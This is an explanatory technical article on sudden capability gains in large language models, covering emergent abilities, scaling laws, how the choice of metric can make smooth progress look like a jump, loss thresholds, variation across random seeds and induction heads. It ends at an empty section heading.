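# Sudden capability gains in large language models: emergence, measurement and training focus

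## What counts as a sudden capability gain?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and it writes by picking a token, adding it to the passage and repeating the process. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, numbers that developers adjust during training, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. Large language models can also translate, do arithmetic, write software and operate other programs. Some of these abilities improved gradually from one model to the next, while others stayed near zero through several rounds of ever larger models and then seemed to appear all at once. A sudden capability gain is a jump of the second kind. Since 2022 researchers have disagreed about how many of these jumps are real, partly because they draw different graphs.

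### How developers train a model

A model starts training with random parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Each next token is already in the text, so nobody has to label the data. The result is a base model, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes as generally not yet fit for practical use.

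Post-training makes a pretrained model useful. The model first imitates example answers, then often learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks and receives rewards. When an automatic check such as a test suite decides the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training, called mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on selected mathematics, code, or transcripts of AI agents at work.

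The stages differ enormously in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the token counts for two open models, counting the training on long documents as part of mid-training:

| Stage | Olmo 3 7B | SmolLM3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion | 8 trillion |
| Mid-training | 150 billion | 3.2 trillion |
| Post-training | 45 billion | 37.5 billion (unique tokens) |

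Post-training accounts for less than 1% of the text in both cases, but token counts understate the effort. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), post-training the larger, 32-billion-parameter model took about 9 of the 56 days, partly because the team ran each stage several times with different settings. Mid-training varies widely in size, accounting for about 2% of the tokens for one of these models and more than a quarter for the other. Several recent coding models were mid-trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), their technical reports rarely explain how the developers built or filtered the data. An outsider comparing two such models therefore seldom knows what one was trained to do that the other was not.

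### What the loss measures

Pretraining loss is the standard measure of how well a base model predicts text that it did not train on. For a held-out text of n tokens,

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(token | all the tokens before it)

where the sum runs over the n tokens. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. If it gave one in a hundred, the token adds 4.6. (The unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat.) Some papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

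Loss falls as scale grows, scale being the size of a training run, counted in parameters, training data or computation. The fall is regular enough to have a formula. A common version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers fit the other constants to experiments. The loss falls smoothly as N or D grows, and each tenfold increase brings a predictable improvement that is smaller than the last. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) note in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, that measurements deviate only slightly from such a fit over several orders of magnitude.

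A single ability can improve sharply while a model's average loss barely changes. Suppose one in a million tokens of the held-out text is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives those answers rises from one in a thousand to nearly one. The model has learned arithmetic, but its loss has dropped by only about 0.000007 nats, too little to see on a graph. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, which varies much more from day to day than seasonal averages do.

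### Scale, training steps and release dates

A sudden capability gain is a jump on a graph whose horizontal axis can show model scale, training steps or release date. On a graph of model scale, each point is a separate, fully trained model, ideally from one family with a common recipe. On a graph of training steps, the points are checkpoints of a single model, saved at intervals during training. On a graph of release date, the points are models as developers released them, and size, data and method may all change from one to the next. The claims that frontier models have departed from the earlier trend since 2024 are based on graphs of release date.

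Scores that jump between model sizes can rise gradually during training. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) examined versions of OPT saved during training. OPT is a family of models that Meta trained on the same data at six sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They chose six multiple-choice tasks on which the finished models improved abruptly with size. During training, scores on those tasks fluctuated considerably but grew continuously. With only six finished models to compare, a steep but continuous improvement can look like a sudden jump.

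Training runs are not always smooth. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed single test items and saw abrupt jumps at random points in a run. A task score averages over many items, which may hide these jumps.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports the reverse case, in which a capability jumps during training but differs little across model sizes. The capability is in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of the run. The final figure was about the same for models of many sizes, except single-layer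 models, which never gained much.

Two generations of Olmo, both with 32 billion parameters, show a sudden gain between release dates. Ettinger and colleagues report that OLMo 2 Instruct scored 4.6% on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, while Olmo 3.1 Think scored 80.6%. The amount of training data does not seem to explain the gain, since Qwen 3 32B was trained on about six times as many tokens as Olmo 3 and scored 80.8%. Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.3%. The newer Olmo was trained differently, with step-by-step reasoning in its mid-training data and far more reinforcement learning. The gain was also uneven, as the score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 37.2% to 30.9%.

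### Emergent abilities

An ability that jumps on the first of these graphs is usually called emergent, a term from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper defines an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and adds that such abilities "would not have been directly predicted by extrapolating a scaling law" from the smaller models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) finds that this is the most widely used definition.

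A sudden capability gain is both sharp and unpredictable. It is sharp if performance stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. A sharp gain isn't necessarily unpredictable, although Wei and colleagues treat unpredictability as a consequence of sharpness. Water, for example, boils abruptly at a known temperature. Extrapolating a flat performance curve would miss the later rise, but researchers might still have predicted it from some other measurement of the small models.

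Three-digit addition is the best-known example of a sudden capability gain. Ganguli and colleagues report that GPT-3 models below 6 billion parameters got under 1% of sums right, the 13-billion model 8% and the 175-billion model 80%. Wei and colleagues place the threshold at 13 billion. Requiring reliable addition would put it much higher, but the family had no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters to show where. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing earns 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full 280-billion model scored 60%.

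The Word in Context test is more informative about unpredictability, because GPT-3's developers made a forecast about it. In the test, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested a different kind of network of similar size. Wei and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM later rose above chance with the same kind of network as GPT-3, when it was scaled from 62 to 540 billion parameters.

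The same paper says that a threshold's location depends on the training data and method, and predicts that later work will lower it. A claim that an ability "emerges at 100 billion parameters" therefore applies only to models trained in a particular way at a particular time. On 14 tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance where LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Better data, including more code and more languages, is one possible reason, though nobody had tested the differences one at a time. At first, training on written instructions seemed to help only models with 68 billion parameters or more, but another group soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. The threshold also depends on how scale is measured. Chinchilla passed the MMLU threshold with a quarter of Gopher's parameters but about the same computation,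 so the threshold fell when measured in parameters but not when measured in computation.

### Measuring a breakthrough

Many of these cases came from BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks contributed by researchers around the world. Its organisers defined a measure of abruptness called breakthroughness. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) restates the formula, which starts with the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a model family. The gap is negative if the lowest score belongs to the larger of the two models. It is then divided by a typical difference in score between neighbouring model sizes, calculated as the square root of the median squared difference. A companion measure, linearity, uses the mean squared difference instead of the median.

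Breakthroughness divides the gap between the highest and lowest scores by the median step, so it is high when one step is much larger than the others. If five models score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 80, the gap is 79 and the median step is 1, so breakthroughness is 79. For scores of 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80, it is only 4. Linearity divides the gap by the root-mean-square step, which a single large step increases, so it is about 2 for the first list and 4 for the second.

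Breakthroughness also depends heavily on which model sizes a developer trained. Adding four models between the last two in the first list, with scores of 20, 35, 50 and 65, lowers it from 79 to about 5, although the underlying ability is the same. GPT-3's model sizes have this kind of gap, jumping from 13 to 175 billion parameters. A high value is therefore best treated as a reason to look more closely.

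### Why surprise matters for safety

Ganguli and colleagues were concerned more with what the curves mean for a developer than with their shape. Scaling laws make a larger model a fairly safe investment because they predict its loss to within a small error, but they don't predict what it will be able to do. If a harmful ability is absent from small models, testing those models gives no warning of it. And because a language model accepts any input, an ability can go unnoticed after release until someone types the right request. Their examples of abrupt gains were harmless (sums, exam questions, short programs), so in 2022 the step to dangerous abilities was an extrapolation, which assumed only that dangerous abilities behave like the others.

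### Four explanations

Four explanations compete for jumps like these, and one jump can have several of them at once.

The first is the scoring. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can hide steady improvement until the answers are nearly perfect, as Schaeffer and two co-authors argued in 2023. Wei and colleagues had seen part of this on six BIG-bench tasks, where small models were already giving the correct answer a higher probability while their scores stayed near chance. They thought scoring was only part of the explanation, because abilities also seemed to emerge on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get exactly right.

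The threshold may also lie in the task itself. Some real work allows no partial credit. A program with one fatal error does not run, and a job with many steps can fail at any of them. A model that becomes steadily more reliable at each step may therefore go fairly quickly from finishing almost no such jobs to finishing most of them. The gain is real for the user even if nothing changed abruptly in the network.

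Sometimes a model does change abruptly on the inside. Olsson and colleagues found that new components, which they call induction heads, formed during the window in which in-context learning appeared. These look back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. In an ordinary network they need at least two layers, which fits the failure of the one-layer models. Some researchers would reserve the word "emergent" for cases with an internal mechanism of this kind, and Berti and colleagues note that most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue have not been tested against that standard.

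The last explanation is training focus, meaning that developers chose data and rewards aimed at the ability. This is the obvious candidate for explaining Olmo's rise on competition mathematics, and it could account for some of PaLM's lead over larger models. Where it holds, a model's size is a poor predictor of when an ability will appear, and much depends on when a developer decides to train for it.

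## How can the choice of metric make smooth progress look like a jump?

Scoring is the easiest of the four explanations to test, because researchers can rescore the same answers with a different metric without training new models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) did this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* and argued that the reported jumps may come from the metric. They accept that larger models do better, but question whether the improvement is sudden.

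### From single tokens to whole answers

The argument starts from the scaling laws. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, and Schaeffer and colleagues assume that this also holds for the tokens that make up the answers to a particular task. To illustrate, they let the loss per token follow a simple power law,

loss = (N/c)^α

where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative, so that the loss shrinks as N grows. Since the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, the model produces the right token with probability p = e^(−loss). This probability rises smoothly too.

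Now suppose that an answer has L tokens, that the model gets each one right with the same probability p, and that an error on one token makes an error on another no more or less likely. The probability of a fully correct answer is then

p × p × … × p = p^L

which is the quantity that exact match estimates. A metric that counts wrong tokens has an expected value of L × (1 − p), a straight line in p. For a ten-token answer the two compare as follows.

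| Probability that each token is right | Answers fully right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

When token accuracy p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 on ten-token answers, the average number of wrong tokens falls from five to three, but exact match barely changes. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one wrong token on average and adds 55 percentage points to exact match. Exact match for an answer of L tokens is p^L, which has a slope of L × p^(L−1). For ten tokens, one extra percentage point of token accuracy therefore adds about 0.02 points of exact match at p = 0.5 and about 3.9 points at p = 0.9. The rise comes later for longer answers. A model gets half of its five-token answers right once p reaches 0.87, but for hundred-token answers it needs 0.993.

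The curve p^L is steep but continuous, though it looks broken when a graph has few points. Suppose the loss per answer token starts at 1 nat and halves with each tenfold increase in parameters. Five models, each ten times the size of the last, would get 0.005%, 0.7%, 8%, 29% and 54% of ten-token answers right. If the developer never trained the third model, the scores would be 0.005%, 0.7%, 29% and 54%, and the fourth model would appear to have acquired a new ability. Schaeffer and colleagues list such gaps among the larger models as one of the causes of apparent emergence.

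### Three tests

The first test used GPT-3 and its instruction-trained versions, because anyone could query them. At the time, OpenAI offered four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues gave the models two worked examples, then asked them to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to get the right answer, performance improved gradually with size.

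Four points, with a 26-fold gap between the last two, are weak evidence that a curve is smooth. The formulas also give a more specific prediction, that exact match should fall geometrically as the answer gets longer, while edit distance should grow roughly in proportion to length. The GPT-3 results approximately followed both patterns.

For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to work from published BIG-bench scores. They reasoned that an ability that really emerges in a model should show up under any reasonable metric. Using breakthroughness, they found possible emergence under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases. That percentage is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on how many tasks used those two metrics. However, they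 add that BIG-bench often scored one task in several ways, and that the other metrics did not show the jumps.

They could also rescore one of these families, Google's LaMDA, directly because BIG-bench had published its outputs. Multiple-choice grade gives a model 1 if it assigns the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The Brier score uses the probabilities. With two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct one. On tasks where LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice grade, it improved smoothly under the Brier score.

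In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps by changing the metric. They used vision models, in which nobody had reported emergent abilities. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, attributes that absence to the less strict metrics that vision researchers use. The team trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the team counted the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, some cutoffs produced an abrupt gain. Networks that classified handwritten characters also showed an abrupt gain when the team gave credit only for getting every character in a sequence right.

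The vision experiments show that harsh scoring is enough to create a jump, but not that it caused the jumps in language models, since the team chose metrics and cutoffs to produce the effect. The paper is somewhat inconsistent about the scope of its conclusion. In the preprint, the team writes that metric choice is "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities", but cautions in the discussion against concluding that language models cannot have them.

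### A smooth score cut at a threshold

The formula p^L does not apply to multiple-choice questions, which Wei and colleagues had raised as an objection to the scoring explanation. But multiple-choice grade can also turn a small improvement into a jump. On a question with two options, if the probability of the correct one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the grade goes from 0 to 1, while the squared error falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

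Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives this mechanism a general form. A model of scale s has a continuous underlying score Z, which varies from case to case and which the benchmark does not report. The benchmark reports only how often the score clears a threshold τ:

reported ability = P(Z > τ)

The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares this effect to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows steadily with practice, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost certain within a short period.

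When success means scoring above a threshold, how suddenly the success rate rises depends on how much the scores vary. Suppose the average score starts two points below the threshold and rises by one point with each tenfold increase in scale, and that scores follow a bell curve around the average. With a standard deviation of 1, the success rates at five successive scales are 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%, a gradual rise. With a standard deviation of 0.25, they are practically 0%, 0%, 50%, 100% and 100%. A benchmark of similar questions can therefore produce a sharper jump than a varied one, even if the models improve at the same rate.

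The right underlying score can be hard to find. Wei and colleagues looked at three classification tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped. Larger models gave higher probability to both the correct and the wrong answers. The two probabilities separated only at a certain scale, and accuracy rose at that point. The loss on the correct answer had therefore fallen without bringing the models steadily closer to choosing it. This seems hard to reconcile with the smooth Brier scores that Schaeffer and colleagues found for the same model family, though the two papers may have examined different tasks.

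### Too few test items

A small test can turn a low success rate into a zero. If a model solves one problem in a thousand and takes a test of 100 problems, it has a 90% chance of solving none. The test would need about 3,000 problems to have a 95% chance of recording even one success. Success rates are this low at the bottom of the p^L curve, so small models can look incapable while they are improving. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance, even under exact match.

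Writing thousands of new problems is not always practical. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead had models attempt the same problem repeatedly. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers until a set number r are correct. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. With up to 100,000 attempts per problem, they could detect success rates of around one in 100,000.

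They applied the method to models they had trained themselves, ranging from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. On one hard programming problem, the three smallest models never succeeded. The next three, with 0.5, 0.9 and 1.5 billion parameters, succeeded in 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81% of attempts. An ordinary test with one attempt per model would very probably have recorded six failures and missed the thirteenfold improvement between the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter models.

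Tiny success rates can be misleading because some are due to luck. One of the tasks was to name a film from a row of emojis, and some film titles are common words, such as "It". Small and large models guessed those titles about equally often, so Hu and colleagues removed 9 of the 50 questions. The method does not yet work for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide such small gains.

### Pooling easy and hard questions

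An average can stay flat while its parts move in opposite directions. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard. Four successively larger models score 40%, 50%, 45% and 65% on the easy half and 20%, 10%, 15% and 30% on the hard half, so their overall scores are 30%, 30%, 30% and 47.5%. The overall score doesn't change until the fourth model, although the scores on both halves changed with each increase in size.

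Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found roughly this pattern. They tested 56 language models on MMLU's 14,042 questions, which they sorted into ten groups by difficulty. On the hardest questions, performance first fell with scale and then rose. On the easiest questions, it rose, fell and rose again. The second rise began at about the scale where overall accuracy took off. Five BIG-bench tasks, including arithmetic and question answering in Persian, showed the same opposing trends to varying degrees.

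One MMLU question suggests why performance might drop for a while as models get larger. The question is where heat *doesn't* flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, smaller models gave the correct option the lowest probability of the four, and one of the two options they rated most likely would have been correct without the "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but doesn't yet account for the negation will do worse on this question than one that guesses at random.

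Wu and Lo measured difficulty by how well the smaller models did, so part of the hard group's later recovery could be regression to the mean, because questions chosen for unusually low scores tend to have higher scores next time. Pooling the groups hides their movement before the threshold, but it doesn't fully explain the jump, because both groups improve together above the threshold. Under Wu and Lo's continuous metric, a variant of the Brier score, the rise remained sharp on MMLU and arithmetic but became smooth on the Persian questions.

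### When only the whole answer counts

Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, defends exact match in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* on the grounds that people who ask for a sum usually want the exact answer. A user who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. Wei accepts that 37 may be closer than −2.591, but argues that any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* gives an example that favors partial credit, in which 376 seems a far better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34.

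Wei has a point about arbitrariness. The correct answer to the second sum is 378, and if each digit is a token, edit distance treats 978 and 376 as equally good because each has one wrong digit. It measures how many tokens are right, not how close the answer is as a number. That is enough for Schaeffer and colleagues, who want to know whether the model's token probabilities changed suddenly. Somebody deciding whether to rely on the model's sums should still look at exact match, because a rise from 3% to 90% changes what the model can be used for, even if its errors disappeared gradually.

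The post on Windows on Theory argues that many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, allow no partial credit. Long chains of actions, such as a day's programming, are the extreme case (discussed in a later section). The post also says that people often don't know how to break a difficult task into parts until somebody has solved it. In those cases, nobody can work out p or L in advance.

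### Smooth in hindsight

A smooth curve drawn afterwards does not show that anyone could have predicted the jump. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities remain unpredictable, since the Stanford paper does not explain which metrics will improve abruptly, or when. Wei likewise points out that the loss curves in the 2022 paper did not show when accuracy would rise. He contrasts this with GPT-4, for which OpenAI predicted some losses from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation.

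Either side could also search for a metric that suits its case. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, so some combinations could show a jump by chance. (They put the total at about a million combinations, but those figures multiply to 88,000.) A sceptic could equally pick a metric that makes a given jump disappear. Edit distance is less open to this suspicion than most metrics, because the team used a formula to derive how it should behave before comparing it with the data.

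In principle, one can also use the formula to forecast a larger model's accuracy by measuring p in small models, extrapolating it to the larger one and raising the result to the power L. Schaeffer and colleagues did not try this, though Hu and colleagues soon made related forecasts for small models, which the later section on prediction covers. The repeated multiplication that makes the curve steep also magnifies any error in extrapolating p. For a hundred-token answer, a forecast of p = 0.99 implies that the model will get 37% of answers right, but if the true value is 0.98, it will get 13%.

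### Errors that come together

Token errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. A model that fails to carry a digit may get several digits wrong, and one that misinterprets the question may get all of them wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues also write in their appendix that the assumption of a constant error rate is "empirically false".

This does less damage to the argument than it seems to. Take one question with a single acceptable string of tokens as its answer. The probability that the model produces it is the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. That is the chain rule of probability, and it holds however the errors are related. Small improvements in each factor still multiply. (Practice is messier, because most problems have several acceptable answers and even one answer can have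 several spellings in tokens. Hu and colleagues give three ways to write "123" with GPT-4's vocabulary, and they sample whole answers partly for this reason.)

The approximation is less accurate when it uses a single average p for questions with different token accuracies. Suppose a model gets 80% of tokens right on average. For ten-token answers, the formula predicts an exact match of 11%. If token accuracy is instead 95% on half the questions and 65% on the other half, the average is still 80%, but exact match is 31%. In the extreme case, where the model gets every token right on four questions out of five and every token wrong on the fifth, exact match is also 80%, so the metric does not exaggerate anything. Errors that cluster on certain questions therefore make exact match rise earlier and less steeply than p^L. For GPT-3's arithmetic, the simple formula seems to have been close enough,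 given how accuracy fell with length. On tasks where errors cluster strongly, a sharp jump would need another explanation.

### Jumps that multiplication cannot produce

The argument so far depends on the model's probabilities on the answer tokens improving smoothly. The overall loss can fall smoothly even if they don't, because a single ability barely affects the loss. If the token probabilities jump, a count of wrong tokens will jump too.

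Wei and colleagues had already tried several partial-credit metrics on three BIG-bench tasks with written answers, and the jumps remained under all of them. But a metric can give partial credit and still be nonlinear. ROUGE-L-Sum, which scores answers by the word sequences they share with reference answers, was among the metrics that showed emergence in the BIG-bench survey. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, it dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose only from 5% to 10%. A jump that persists under such a metric is therefore weak evidence against their argument.

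Hu and colleagues devised a stricter test, which keeps exact match and asks whether multiplication can account for the shape of the curve. If the loss on answer tokens follows a power law, the success rate is exp(−L × (N/c)^α). Taking the logarithm, reversing the sign and taking the logarithm again gives

log(−log(success rate)) = log L + α × (log N − log c)

which is a straight line when plotted against log N. If some steps of a task improve faster than others, the line bends, but only in one direction. The easy steps drive progress at first and the hardest step limits it later, so progress on this scale slows down. Hu and colleagues prove that a product of such steps can never make it speed up.

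They then plotted eight BIG-bench tasks that ask a model to pick up an odd pattern from examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of the eight, progress sped up. Multiplying steps that each follow a power law cannot produce those curves. The experiment was small, with 20 questions per task and no model above 2.4 billion parameters, and it does not show what caused the curves. Hu and colleagues suggest that a network may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that one that improves faster takes over as the model grows. Two such mechanisms fitted the curves better than one, but they call their check of this idea superficial.

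More direct evidence has since accumulated. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, accepts that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence. But it argues that this explanation is incomplete, because researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in the internal representations of single models during training.

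## Which jumps are real changes inside the model?

A jump that comes from the scoring should disappear under a continuous metric, but several jumps remain. In small networks, researchers have also identified the parts that changed when an ability appeared, and in some cases made the ability appear earlier by changing those parts.

### Loss thresholds

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. The team trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The three trained longest had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and processed 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. The team saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 benchmarks.

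Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and common sense, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

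Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models lack it at a higher loss and have it at a lower one. With L for the loss and η for the threshold, performance above chance is

f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f rises as the loss falls. With the amount of training data fixed, the scaling law for loss reduces to L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, in which only the number of parameters N varies. Setting this expression equal to η gives the size at which the ability should appear:

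N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

More training data lowers the loss, so a smaller model can reach the threshold. This fits the results for LLaMA, whose 13-billion-parameter model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text.

The formula describes a bend in the curve more than a jump. In the experiments, scores rose gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. Still, extrapolating from the flat part of the curve would have predicted no rise.

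The bend remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer. The Brier score was harder to interpret because it improved even before models reached the threshold. They give an example in which such an improvement is not progress. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), while one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75, although neither uses the question. A falling Brier score can mean only that a model is becoming less overconfident, and in the experiment the models did no better than uniform guessing until they reached the threshold.

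This may explain why Schaeffer and colleagues found smooth Brier scores for LaMDA although its probabilities for right and wrong answers separated only at a certain size. By Du and colleagues' reckoning, only the largest model in Schaeffer and colleagues' graphs beat uniform guessing. (They had to infer how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the scores.)

Wu and Lo's variant of the Brier score ignores how a model divides probability among the wrong options, though overconfidence still lowers the score. Jumps on MMLU and arithmetic stayed sharp under this measure, which is further evidence that scoring does not fully explain sudden gains. Wu and Lo suggest that the temporary drop on easy questions occurs because mid-sized models overfit, or fit noise in their training data, and that much larger models overcome this. The explanation comes from earlier research, and they did not test it inside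 the models.

A developer can learn from a loss threshold when an ability appears, but not what changed inside the model. The figure of 2.2 applies only to one body of text and one way of dividing it into tokens, since losses on different texts are not comparable. It is also unclear why word problems and law questions should share a threshold. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty matters, because RACE, a reading test in a similar multiple-choice format, showed no threshold.

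### Identical recipes, different results

Every training run involves chance. A number called the random seed determines the model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. Large runs are expensive, so developers usually train one model per size. Their graphs therefore cannot show how much the results depend on the seed.

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind most large language models) to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. They trained 200 models of each size, each with a different random seed. At many sizes, the models split into one group that mostly succeeded on the longer sums and another that mostly failed. As model size increased, the share of successful models and their average accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

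If q is the probability that a run succeeds, the average score at a given size is

q × (average of successful runs) + (1 − q) × (average of failed runs)

Suppose q, the chance that a training run succeeds, rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% over five model sizes, and that successful runs score 100% and failed ones 0%. The average score then rises in a straight line. But a developer who trains one model per size might see scores of 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% and 100%, and conclude that the ability needs a model of the fourth size. Another developer with different seeds could see the jump at the second size. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found one seed whose scores jumped between sizes and another whose scores rose almost linearly, with the same data and settings.

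The addition task also had a real minimum model size. Highly successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A graph with one model per size would probably have put the minimum too high.

The runs still split into two groups when the team used a continuous metric, scoring each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, so exact-match scoring did not cause the split.

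To test larger models without training them from scratch, the team took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and continued pretraining on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU data, most runs scored near 0% because the models didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, some runs stayed near 0% while others scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around chance or better. The version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level with only 10%. Across runs, the loss on MMLU answers also split into two groups, while the ordinary pretraining loss formed only one.

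Most of the gains and losses in this experiment were in the ability to answer in the right format. Zhao and colleagues think format also causes the jumps in MMLU scores with scale. Du and colleagues' result on RACE suggests that format is not the whole explanation, since their models could handle a similar format well before their MMLU scores rose.

In one grammar experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule of English, which depends on sentence structure, and a shallower rule that depends on word order. On test sentences that distinguished the two, three-layer models scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Six-layer models all tended to follow one rule. Most followed the correct one and scored 100%, but some followed the word-order rule and scored 0%.

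### Induction heads

Transformers move information between tokens through components called attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then brings in information from each in proportion to its weight. The full set of weights is the head's attention pattern.

The induction heads that formed during the early jump in in-context learning depend on a head in an earlier layer. The earlier head copies information about each token into the token after it. The induction head then attends to a token whose predecessor matches the current token, and raises the probability of that token coming next. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it attends to the earlier "sat", which carries the information that "cat" came before it, and makes "sat" a more likely next token.

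Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads caused the jump, since the timing alone could not show this. They altered the architecture so that a head could use information about the previous token without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models developed substantial in-context learning for the first time, and deeper models developed it sooner. The team also removed heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

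The evidence is weaker for larger models, because the team had no removal experiments for its full-scale models and only about 15 checkpoints for some of them. These models may have been learning at that moment to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together.

The change also made some predictions worse. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, models became better at completing "Dursleys" when the name recurred, but worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

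Later experiments with very small networks support the causal account. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a network had to choose the right label from examples in its input. It first learned to pick at random between the two labels in the input, and then its accuracy jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces the training of a simple transformer to changes in 19 quantities, three of which make up an induction head. When only those three could change, the head still formed, slightly earlier than before.

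### Finding the moment of change

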